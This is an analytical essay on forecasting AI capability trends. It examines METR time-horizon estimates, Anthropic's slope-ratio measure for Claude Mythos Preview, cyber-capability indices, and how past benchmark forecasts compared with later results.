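Suppose that the tasks show that a model succeeds at 70% of four-hour tasks but reveal little about longer ones. The log-odds of 70% are about 0.85. If each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds by β, the curve reaches 50% after 0.85/β doublings:

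horizon = 4 × 2^(0.85/β) hours

This gives 13 hours for β = 0.5, 17 hours for β = 0.4 and 28 hours for β = 0.3. An error in the slope that raises the horizon also changes it more than an equal error in the opposite direction, which helps explain why the top of Opus 4.6's interval is so far above the estimate.

METR first estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate to 8 or 20 hours. On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in the fit, a penalty on β² that had made every success curve slightly too shallow. A shallower curve takes longer to fall to 50%, so the mistake had inflated the horizons of the strongest models. The correction lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 by 17%, to about 12 hours, and had less effect on earlier models.

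Most other reasonable changes to the analysis would lower the estimate further. METR found that using different curve shapes reduces recent 50% horizons by up to 35%. Allowing for noise in the human times might reduce them by about another 30%, although METR couldn't rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%.

The choice of tasks matters at least as much. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. Leaving them out changed most models' 50% horizons by only 5 to 10%, but it cut Opus 4.6's to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop came from a few machine-learning tasks that Opus 4.6 nearly always completed and Opus 4.5 completed at most half the time. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop just reflects how much a few tasks can change the estimate.

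Those few tasks also affect where a joined-point plot shows a jump. If Opus 4.6's horizon is 12 hours, the segment from Opus 4.5 doubles every two months and the next one, to Mythos Preview's 16 hours, doubles every five. If Opus 4.6's horizon is 7 hours and 11 minutes, the first segment doubles every four and a half months and the second in less than two. (This assumes that Mythos Preview's own horizon stays at 16 hours without the public tasks, which it might not.)

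### The slope ratio

Anthropic publishes a *system card*, a document of test results, with each major model. The card for Mythos Preview introduced a measure of acceleration based on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index. Anthropic keeps only the models that raised its own record, chooses one of them as the breakpoint, and fits a line to each side:

slope ratio = rate of progress after the breakpoint / rate before it

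A ratio of 1 means no change. Anthropic tried each of the last three models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint and reported ratios between 1.86 and 4.3. The slopes below come from the card's chart, as given in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

The last column is for an invented series with the same release dates. The series rises exactly 15 points a year, except that its final score is 6 points above that trend. The later slope comes from a least-squares line through the breakpoint model and all later models.

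| Breakpoint | AECI points a year before | AECI points a year after | Slope ratio | Ratio in the invented series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 | 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 | 3.4 |

One high score at the end is enough to produce ratios much like Anthropic's. The 6 points are realistic, since Anthropic later put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the trend line through its earlier models, or about five months ahead at the earlier rate of improvement.

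Anthropic's choice of breakpoint model hardly affects the slope before the break but strongly affects the slope after it, because a later breakpoint leaves fewer models to determine the second slope. With the break at Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview is the only later model, so the second line is the same as the last segment of a joined-point plot. In the invented series, each extra point in the final score then adds 6 points a year to the second slope and 0.4 to the ratio. With the break at Sonnet 4.5, each extra point adds 1.7 points a year to the slope and about 0.1 to the ratio.

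If the final score were 3 points too high instead of 6, the three ratios would be 1.3, 1.5 and 2.2. They would be the same whether the extra points came from a measurement error, a one-off jump or two months of faster progress.

Anthropic acknowledges that the trend line has few points and that Mythos Preview's score has large error bars because most of the benchmarks are too easy for it. Anthropic is most concerned about the choice of benchmarks, since another reasonable selection could make the model look stronger or weaker. The error bars come from 100 refits, each with a random 80% of the benchmarks, so they show the effect of dropping some of Anthropic's benchmarks but not of using different ones. Anthropic concluded in the card that the trend bent upwards by an amount that "varies significantly" with the data and method, but did not know whether the change would last.

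According to the card, Anthropic also checked whether every earlier model had looked like a break when it was new, since another apparent break would then mean little. It did this by refitting the index at each earlier release date, using only the data available at the time.

After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research, and it didn't think AI had doubled its rate of progress. Outsiders can't check this explanation because Anthropic kept the details secret.

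### Seven months ahead at exploiting flaws

The evidence for a jump is stronger for hacking. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. Most of them test whether a model can exploit a software flaw, for example to run its own code on the target machine. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the straight-line trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month as Mythos Preview, was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

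Unlike METR's interval, this one rules out the possibility that Mythos Preview was on trend. But GPT-5.5's lead makes the seven months harder to interpret. If models from two companies were above the line at about the same time, the industry's trend may already have become steeper, which would explain part of Mythos Preview's lead.

The review also explains why some people thought Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5. Some testers had used an early version, which was about as good as GPT-5.5 at hacking, but the organisations with access received a much stronger version in April. Several of the benchmarks were also too close to saturation to show the difference. METR's 16-hour figure is for an early version too. A chart that places it at the April release date combines one version's score with another's date, much like the old Gemini 1.5 Pro entry in Epoch AI's index.

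Epoch AI found it much less clear whether Mythos Preview was a large advance at finding flaws. At 21 notable organisations, recorded serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, which is a huge spike on a chart. However, Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of the model to search for flaws, and earlier models might have found many of the same ones with that much effort.

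Mythos Preview's results were less impressive on curl, a widely used code library that its maintainers had reportedly already checked with several AI scanners. The model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks the model's advantage in finding flaws probably lies in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, called the model "a step up" in a field that was already improving rapidly.

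### What later models showed

The next two releases didn't settle whether Mythos Preview was an outlier, a jump or the start of a bend. Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview and placed it only about 1 point above the old AECI line. Opus 4.8 followed in May, and Anthropic (2026) said this model didn't advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview. But Opus models are smaller than Mythos models, so they could stay near the old line even if the larger models had moved to a higher one.

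The next Mythos model is much better evidence that Mythos Preview was not an outlier. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model generally did better than an early version of Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that every public model METR had tested had failed. METR couldn't put an upper limit on the model's ability but considered the results consistent with a roughly on-trend advance. Mythos 5 also scored higher than Mythos Preview on CyScenarioBench, which tests complete hacking attacks. Epoch AI lists 16.6% for Opus 4.8, 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 36.7% for Mythos 5.

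Later AECI scores are more consistent with a bend in the trend, with or without a jump. In METR's November chart of Anthropic's models, the recent trend is about 29 points a year, according to dprkay. The Mythos Preview card gave almost the same rates, 28.8 and 29.6, after its two earlier breakpoints. The rate of 67.4 after Opus 4.6, calculated from the last segment alone, did not continue. At its old rate, Anthropic would have gained 7 or 8 points in the six months after Mythos Preview, compared with 14 or 15 at the new rate.

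The trend for Anthropic's models therefore seems to have started bending several models before Mythos Preview. There may also have been a jump at Mythos Preview, since dprkay's fit with both a bend and a jump is good, but the size of the jump is uncertain.

The 16-hour estimate now looks ordinary for the industry as a whole. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that growth was still exponential after METR added much longer tasks. Counting back from GPT-6 Astra's 40-hour week in early September, using Faisal's doubling time of 3.6 months, gives about 16 hours on 7 April. The closeness of the match is partly luck, because the figures are rounded and the tasks have changed.

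OpenAI may also have sped up in early 2026. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examine how well 13 OpenAI models predict text from a fixed sample of the company's own code. The models' error, measured as log-perplexity, fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. This slope ratio is so high partly because the earlier rate was tiny. If that rate had been 0.03, the ratio would be 5.2. The ratio can't be compared directly with one on the AECI, because nobody knows how many AECI points correspond to a given fall in log-perplexity.

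## Forecasts from trends checked against later scores

Some forecasts that extended trends in AI scores are now old enough to check against later results. Most of the large errors have one of five causes: scores jumped after the line was fitted, the benchmark saturated, the line averaged out a bend, the curve had the wrong shape, or the benchmark didn't represent the outcome that mattered. Joining the points would have helped forecasters anticipate some of these errors but made others worse.

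### A jump after the fit

In August 2021, machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt's research group asked professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best scores on four benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of contest problems that the group had released, on which the best score was then 6.9%. According to Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022), the forecasters expected 12.7% by the end of June 2022 and a little over 50% by June 2025. Steinhardt thought the 2025 figure was surprisingly high. On 30 June 2022, Google published a score of 50.3%.

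The forecasts for 2022 and 2025 lie close to an S-curve in percentages, which was a reasonable choice. In log-odds, that curve is a straight line rising about 0.7 a year. But in the first year, the log-odds of the actual score rose about four times as much as forecast.

They also underestimated MMLU, the test of general knowledge, predicting 57.1% when the best score was 68%. Both results fell outside their 90% ranges. Progress was somewhat faster than they expected on a video benchmark and somewhat slower on a test that uses images altered to fool a model.

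Forecasters with a good record also underestimated progress on MATH, so carelessness doesn't explain the miss. Steinhardt paid one such group, Samotsvety, about $2,500 for a separate forecast, and the actual result of 50.3% was around the 75th percentile of what the group expected for 2026. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt recalls that the experts involved, Steinhardt included, had underestimated progress too.

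A commenter on the first review offers a better explanation. The only MATH scores available in mid-2021 came from GPT-2 and GPT-3, which were tested without writing out their reasoning or choosing the most common of several answers. Google's model did both. The forecasters had extended a trend based on older methods, and a new method then produced a jump.

Joining the points wouldn't have helped, because a line between two very low scores doesn't show the effect of methods nobody has tried. The history of other benchmarks would have been a better guide. The same commenter points out that scores on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its introduction.

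The size of the miss also depended on the date. Had the forecast come due a day earlier, Google's score wouldn't have counted.

### Saturation and the 2025 survey

Forecasters did much better in a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. The table gives the 421 participants' median forecasts for the end of 2025, as reported in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. OpenAI announced o3 soon after the survey opened, so the table also shows o3's effect on the starting scores.

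| Benchmark | Starting score | After o3 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55.0% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | – | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2.0% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

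The FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right, although o3 accounted for more than half of the rise from 2% to 40.7%. Ajeya Cotra, who finished third in the survey, registered a forecast about a week before the o3 announcement. She overestimated progress on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath.

SWE-bench Verified was the only benchmark on which the median forecast was too high. Some participants forecast scores near 90%, arguing that benchmarks usually saturate quickly once scores reach the steep part of the S-curve. Epoch AI considers a ceiling near that level plausible, since 5 to 10% of the problems probably contain errors and all the models it has run have together solved 87%. Scores approached the ceiling more slowly than expected. From o3's 71.7%, the log-odds rose by 0.5 in 2025, about half the increase the median forecast required.

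Joined points would have made this error worse. The most recent segment rose 16.7 points, and continuing at that rate would soon have taken the score past 100%. Segments show saturation only after scores have begun to flatten, so estimating the ceiling separately is more useful. Some participants forecast RE-Bench scores above 1.82, the average of the maximum scores its designers thought possible.

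The Cybench forecasts show the opposite mistake. Many of the participants who explained their low forecasts hadn't extended the existing trend, and some expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores. Fitting a line to the earlier scores might have made their forecasts more accurate.

### A jump that did not come

At the start of 2025, Greenblatt thought there were good arguments for very fast progress that year. Companies were greatly increasing their use of reinforcement learning, and several were training models much larger than GPT-4. Greenblatt explained in August that this might have produced a 50% time horizon of 8 hours by then. GPT-5, which had just come out, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes.

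Greenblatt therefore lowered the probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%. Greenblatt now expected time horizons to double about every 170 days for the next two years, reaching two working weeks around the start of 2028. Greenblatt also noted that the faster progress of 2025 might have been a one-time gain from o3, followed by a return to the historical rate.

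This correction went too far. Starting from GPT-5's horizon, a doubling time of 170 days predicts a horizon of one 40-hour working week in July 2027. If Faisal's report of a working-week horizon for GPT-6 Astra is right, the model reached that length in September 2026, about ten months earlier than predicted.

Joining the points would have made the overcorrection more likely. In version 1.0 of METR's chart, the doubling time was 68 days on the segment leading up to o3 and 204 days on the segment after it, which looks like a one-time gain followed by a return to the old pace. Part of that apparent slowdown disappeared when METR switched to a later set of tasks.

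### A bend averaged away

On 14 January 2026, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. The record at the time was Claude Opus 4.5's 4 hours and 49 minutes. Cotra explains that horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra set the median higher because recent progress might have been faster.

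The table shows how much the forecast depended on the period used for the trend. It extends Opus 4.5's time horizon to 31 December 2026 using doubling times from version 1.0 of METR's chart, the version Cotra had.

| Trend extended | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Line through models since 2019 | 196 days | 20 hours |
| Line through models since 2023 | 165 days | 26 hours |
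| Line through models since 2024 | 109 days | 62 hours |
| Segment from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5 | 102 days | 74 hours |

GPT-6 Astra's time horizon of one working week reached the 80th percentile of Cotra's forecast with four months of the year left. The trend line starting in 2019 was too low because it averaged the slow growth of the early years with the faster growth since 2024.

In this case joined points would have given a warning, since extending the last segment gives 74 hours. But two weeks after Cotra's forecast, METR published version 1.1, in which the same segment has a doubling time of 188 days and gives about 24 hours, which was Cotra's median. The segment was a good reason to try fitting a line to recent models alone, but it changed too much between versions to give a reliable forecast.

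Some of the miss may come from the change of tasks. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared seven models measured on both versions and found that one doubling in version 1.0 corresponds to about 1.2 doublings in version 1.1, with a 95% range of 1.02 to 1.39. If that relationship holds for longer tasks, Cotra's 24 hours on the old tasks would equal about 37 hours on the newer ones. GPT-6 Astra still passed that level four months early, on a third set of tasks. Costa argues that a dated forecast is therefore a claim about a particular version of a benchmark. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the change to version 1.1 was also one reason a project member moved their median forecast for when AI could automate coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

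Cotra dropped the January forecast of 24 hours in early March, after METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. That estimate was very uncertain, so Cotra also looked at individual tasks. Of the 19 software tasks that should take a person more than 8 hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least once and 4 reliably. Cotra's new guess was over 100 hours by the end of the year. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months from GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours, it would reach about 85 hours on 31 December. The March guess therefore looks much better than the January one, though perhaps a little high.

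Cotra also doubted that such a horizon would mean much. A large software project might take one person months, but a team could divide it into tasks of a few days. If AI agents can divide work the same way, a model that handles two-week tasks might complete much longer projects, and its horizon could rise sharply without a similar rise in its underlying ability. Cotra concluded that there was no longer a solid trend to rule out the automation of AI research in the near future.

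In January, Cotra also forecast that the ECI record would rise from 154 to 169 by the end of 2026, based on a recent rate of 15.5 points a year. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November. The single line fitted to the 2023–2025 records gives 165 for that month, and Epoch AI's steeper line after April 2024 gives about 170. Allowing for the faster growth after April 2024 cuts the error from 9 points to about 4. Epoch AI's periodic refitting of the index can't explain all of the remaining error if it moves scores by only about a point, as it did for Gemini 3 Pro.

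A larger group of forecasters made a similar error in the spring. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey conducted from 20 April to 11 May, when the record 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. Respondents forecast what the longest would be at the end of 2026. The median was 3.4 hours for AI experts, 3.5 for superforecasters (people with an excellent forecasting record) and 3 for the public. Going from 1.5 to 3.5 hours by the end of December requires a doubling time of about 210 days, which is close to the historical seven months and much longer than the recent doubling time.

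On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Even at the slow rate of one doubling every 196 days, the horizon would reach 8 hours by the end of the year. The median expert had forecast an even chance of an 8-hour horizon by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. No end-of-year figure is available yet. If the later GPT-6 Astra has the same ratio between its 50% and 80% horizons as Mythos Preview, its 80% horizon is already about 8 hours.

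A line joining the points could have shown the survey's participants this rise only if it had included the newest point. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview two weeks before the survey opened, but METR's result did not come out for another month. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, recommend following several indicators in real time, with systems that can detect discontinuities as well as extend trends. They also warn that too few forecasts of advanced AI have reached their target dates to show which methods are reliable.

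### Curves with the wrong shape

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, included a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last. In *tdko's Shortform*, a discussion of GPT-5's results started by tdo (2025), a commenter noted that this curve put the 80% horizon at 4 hours at the end of 2025. GPT-5's was 25 minutes, up from 20 minutes for o3. To reach 4 hours in time, the horizon would have had to double every 45 days. The commenter thought this very unlikely, and the record was only 1.5 hours in April 2026.

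The joined points were useful as a warning here, because the small step from o3 to GPT-5 was far below the curve. But extending that step would also have been a mistake, since it implies a doubling time of almost a year and a horizon of about 40 minutes in April 2026, less than half the actual record.

Members of the AI Futures Project made similar errors on other benchmarks. The project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* acknowledges that two of them did worst on RE-Bench in the AI Digest survey and another did worst on SWE-bench Verified, all because they expected too much progress.

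Ge and colleagues expected the opposite. Their February 2026 paper used the time horizons of 15 record-setting models, the latest from 19 November 2025. They first fitted a single S-curve, the shape METR had rejected. Such a curve is steepest at its *inflection point*, where it reaches half its ceiling. The fit put that point at 6 June 2025, which suggested growth had already begun to slow.

This implies a very low ceiling of roughly 3 to 4 hours. The record horizon was about 1.5 hours for o3 in April 2025 and 1.8 hours for Grok 4 in July, and the curve is halfway to its ceiling in June. Claude Opus 4.5, released five days after the last model in the data and eleven weeks before the date on the paper, had already passed that level.

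The choice of scale helps explain the low ceiling. The fit minimised the sum of squared errors in minutes, so a 10% miss for GPT-5 added about 190 to the total, while a forecast of zero for GPT-4, whose horizon was about 5 minutes, would have added less than 30. The few newest models therefore determined most of the curve. On a logarithmic scale, the same percentage miss adds about the same amount for any model.

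The paper's main forecast comes from the model described earlier, which multiplies base ability by a term for reasoning. The model fits an S-curve to each, with inflection points at 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential curve until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off.

Its mean squared error was 204, compared with 340 for METR's exponential and 2,875 for a version in which both parts grow exponentially. The single S-curve had the lowest error, at 27. Ge and colleagues warn that these comparisons aren't fair, because the curves were designed to minimise different errors and have different numbers of parameters. They also measured the errors on the data they had used to fit the curves. A low error measured this way can mean little, since the single S-curve scored best even though its ceiling was already too low.

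The plateau has not appeared. According to Faisal, horizons were still doubling every 3.6 months in November. Both forecasts were probably too low even before they diverged. Extending GPT-5's horizon at METR's original rate of one doubling every seven months gives about 7 hours in early July, but Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours in February.

The forecast did assume that no major breakthrough would follow reasoning. To show how exponential growth could come from a series of technologies, Ge and colleagues analysed a product of k S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points:

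f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

Here σ is the S-shaped function from the ECI formula, and α is the time between inflection points. Well before its inflection point, each factor grows exponentially, and afterwards it is nearly constant. Overall growth therefore slows each time a factor levels off, and it stops after the last one. (On a logarithmic scale this simplified product can only slow down. The fitted model can also speed up, because its reasoning term starts at zero.)

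The formula doesn't determine k, the number of technologies still to come. Someone who accepts the theory could say that larger models or new training methods in 2026 supplied another S-curve. That would preserve the theory's explanation of past growth but not its dated forecast. It would also make the theory hard to test, unless people agree beforehand on what counts as a breakthrough.

*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post from early 2026, made the milder prediction that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets and could no longer grow so quickly. Progress hadn't slowed by November 2026, since a doubling time of 3.6 months is still a tenfold increase a year, but the forecast also covers 2027.

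On a logarithmic vertical axis, the joined points would have given readers reason to doubt the predicted plateau, because they keep rising steeply and show no approaching ceiling. On a linear axis in hours, the horizons of late 2024 and 2025 look like a nearly straight climb, which fits the middle of an S-curve and so is consistent with a later plateau.

### Benchmark trends and real work

An accurate forecast of a benchmark can still mislead people about the work the benchmark is supposed to represent. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark trends with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. For the same models, the 80% horizons that benchmarks imply are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

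Naam also gives larger ratios, based on the best model available on 1 September 2026. Benchmarks imply an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for that model, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). The ratios of 33 and 41 are fairer because they compare each company's models with themselves. Both sets of ratios use benchmark horizons estimated from ECI scores, so an error in that conversion would change them.

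Naam finds that the gap is growing. Between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly than an extension of METR's chart would predict. A forecaster could correct for a constant gap fairly easily. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at the latest rate the horizon for real work would trail the benchmark horizon by about 18 months. If the gap keeps growing, however, the benchmark trend will overstate how fast the horizon for real work rises, as well as how long it is. Four months is a short test, and staff may give better models harder work, which would hold down the measured horizon.

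Naam responds to three objections: that the ECI may be the wrong measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and that some real tasks may be impossible. Impossible tasks could greatly shorten an 80% horizon. In the earlier hypothetical model, the log-odds of success fall by 0.6 with each doubling of task length. If 15% of requests were impossible at every length, the model would need to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, and its 80% horizon would be a fifth as long. If 20% were impossible, it would have no 80% horizon. Impossible requests could explain much of the size of the gap, but they would explain its growth only if they became more common or if the success rate on other tasks had little room left to improve.

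METR (2026) had warned about this kind of gap before Naam's post, in a January note on the limits of time horizons. METR explained that horizons differ between fields by orders of magnitude. They are similar for software and mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. For some work, task length may not be the right measure of difficulty. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's chance of success.

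METR's choice of tasks may also affect the trend. METR says it mostly creates tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within one or two years. A forecaster who extends scores on those tasks to all work assumes that models will become able to do the rest at the same rate.

For their November update, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that depend more on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the broader tests and wasn't surprised by the results. The results support Naam's point about how well models do real work, but a single round of tests can't show how fast they are improving at it.

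Benchmarks can also make forecasters too pessimistic about real-world effects. The AI Digest participants who forecast benchmark scores well expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. Epoch AI calculates that with the correct figure of about $6.4 billion, the two- to threefold growth that many participants expected would still have given at most $19 billion. Joining the benchmark scores differently wouldn't have helped with this error, or with the gap that Naam describes, because the missing information was about revenue and real work.
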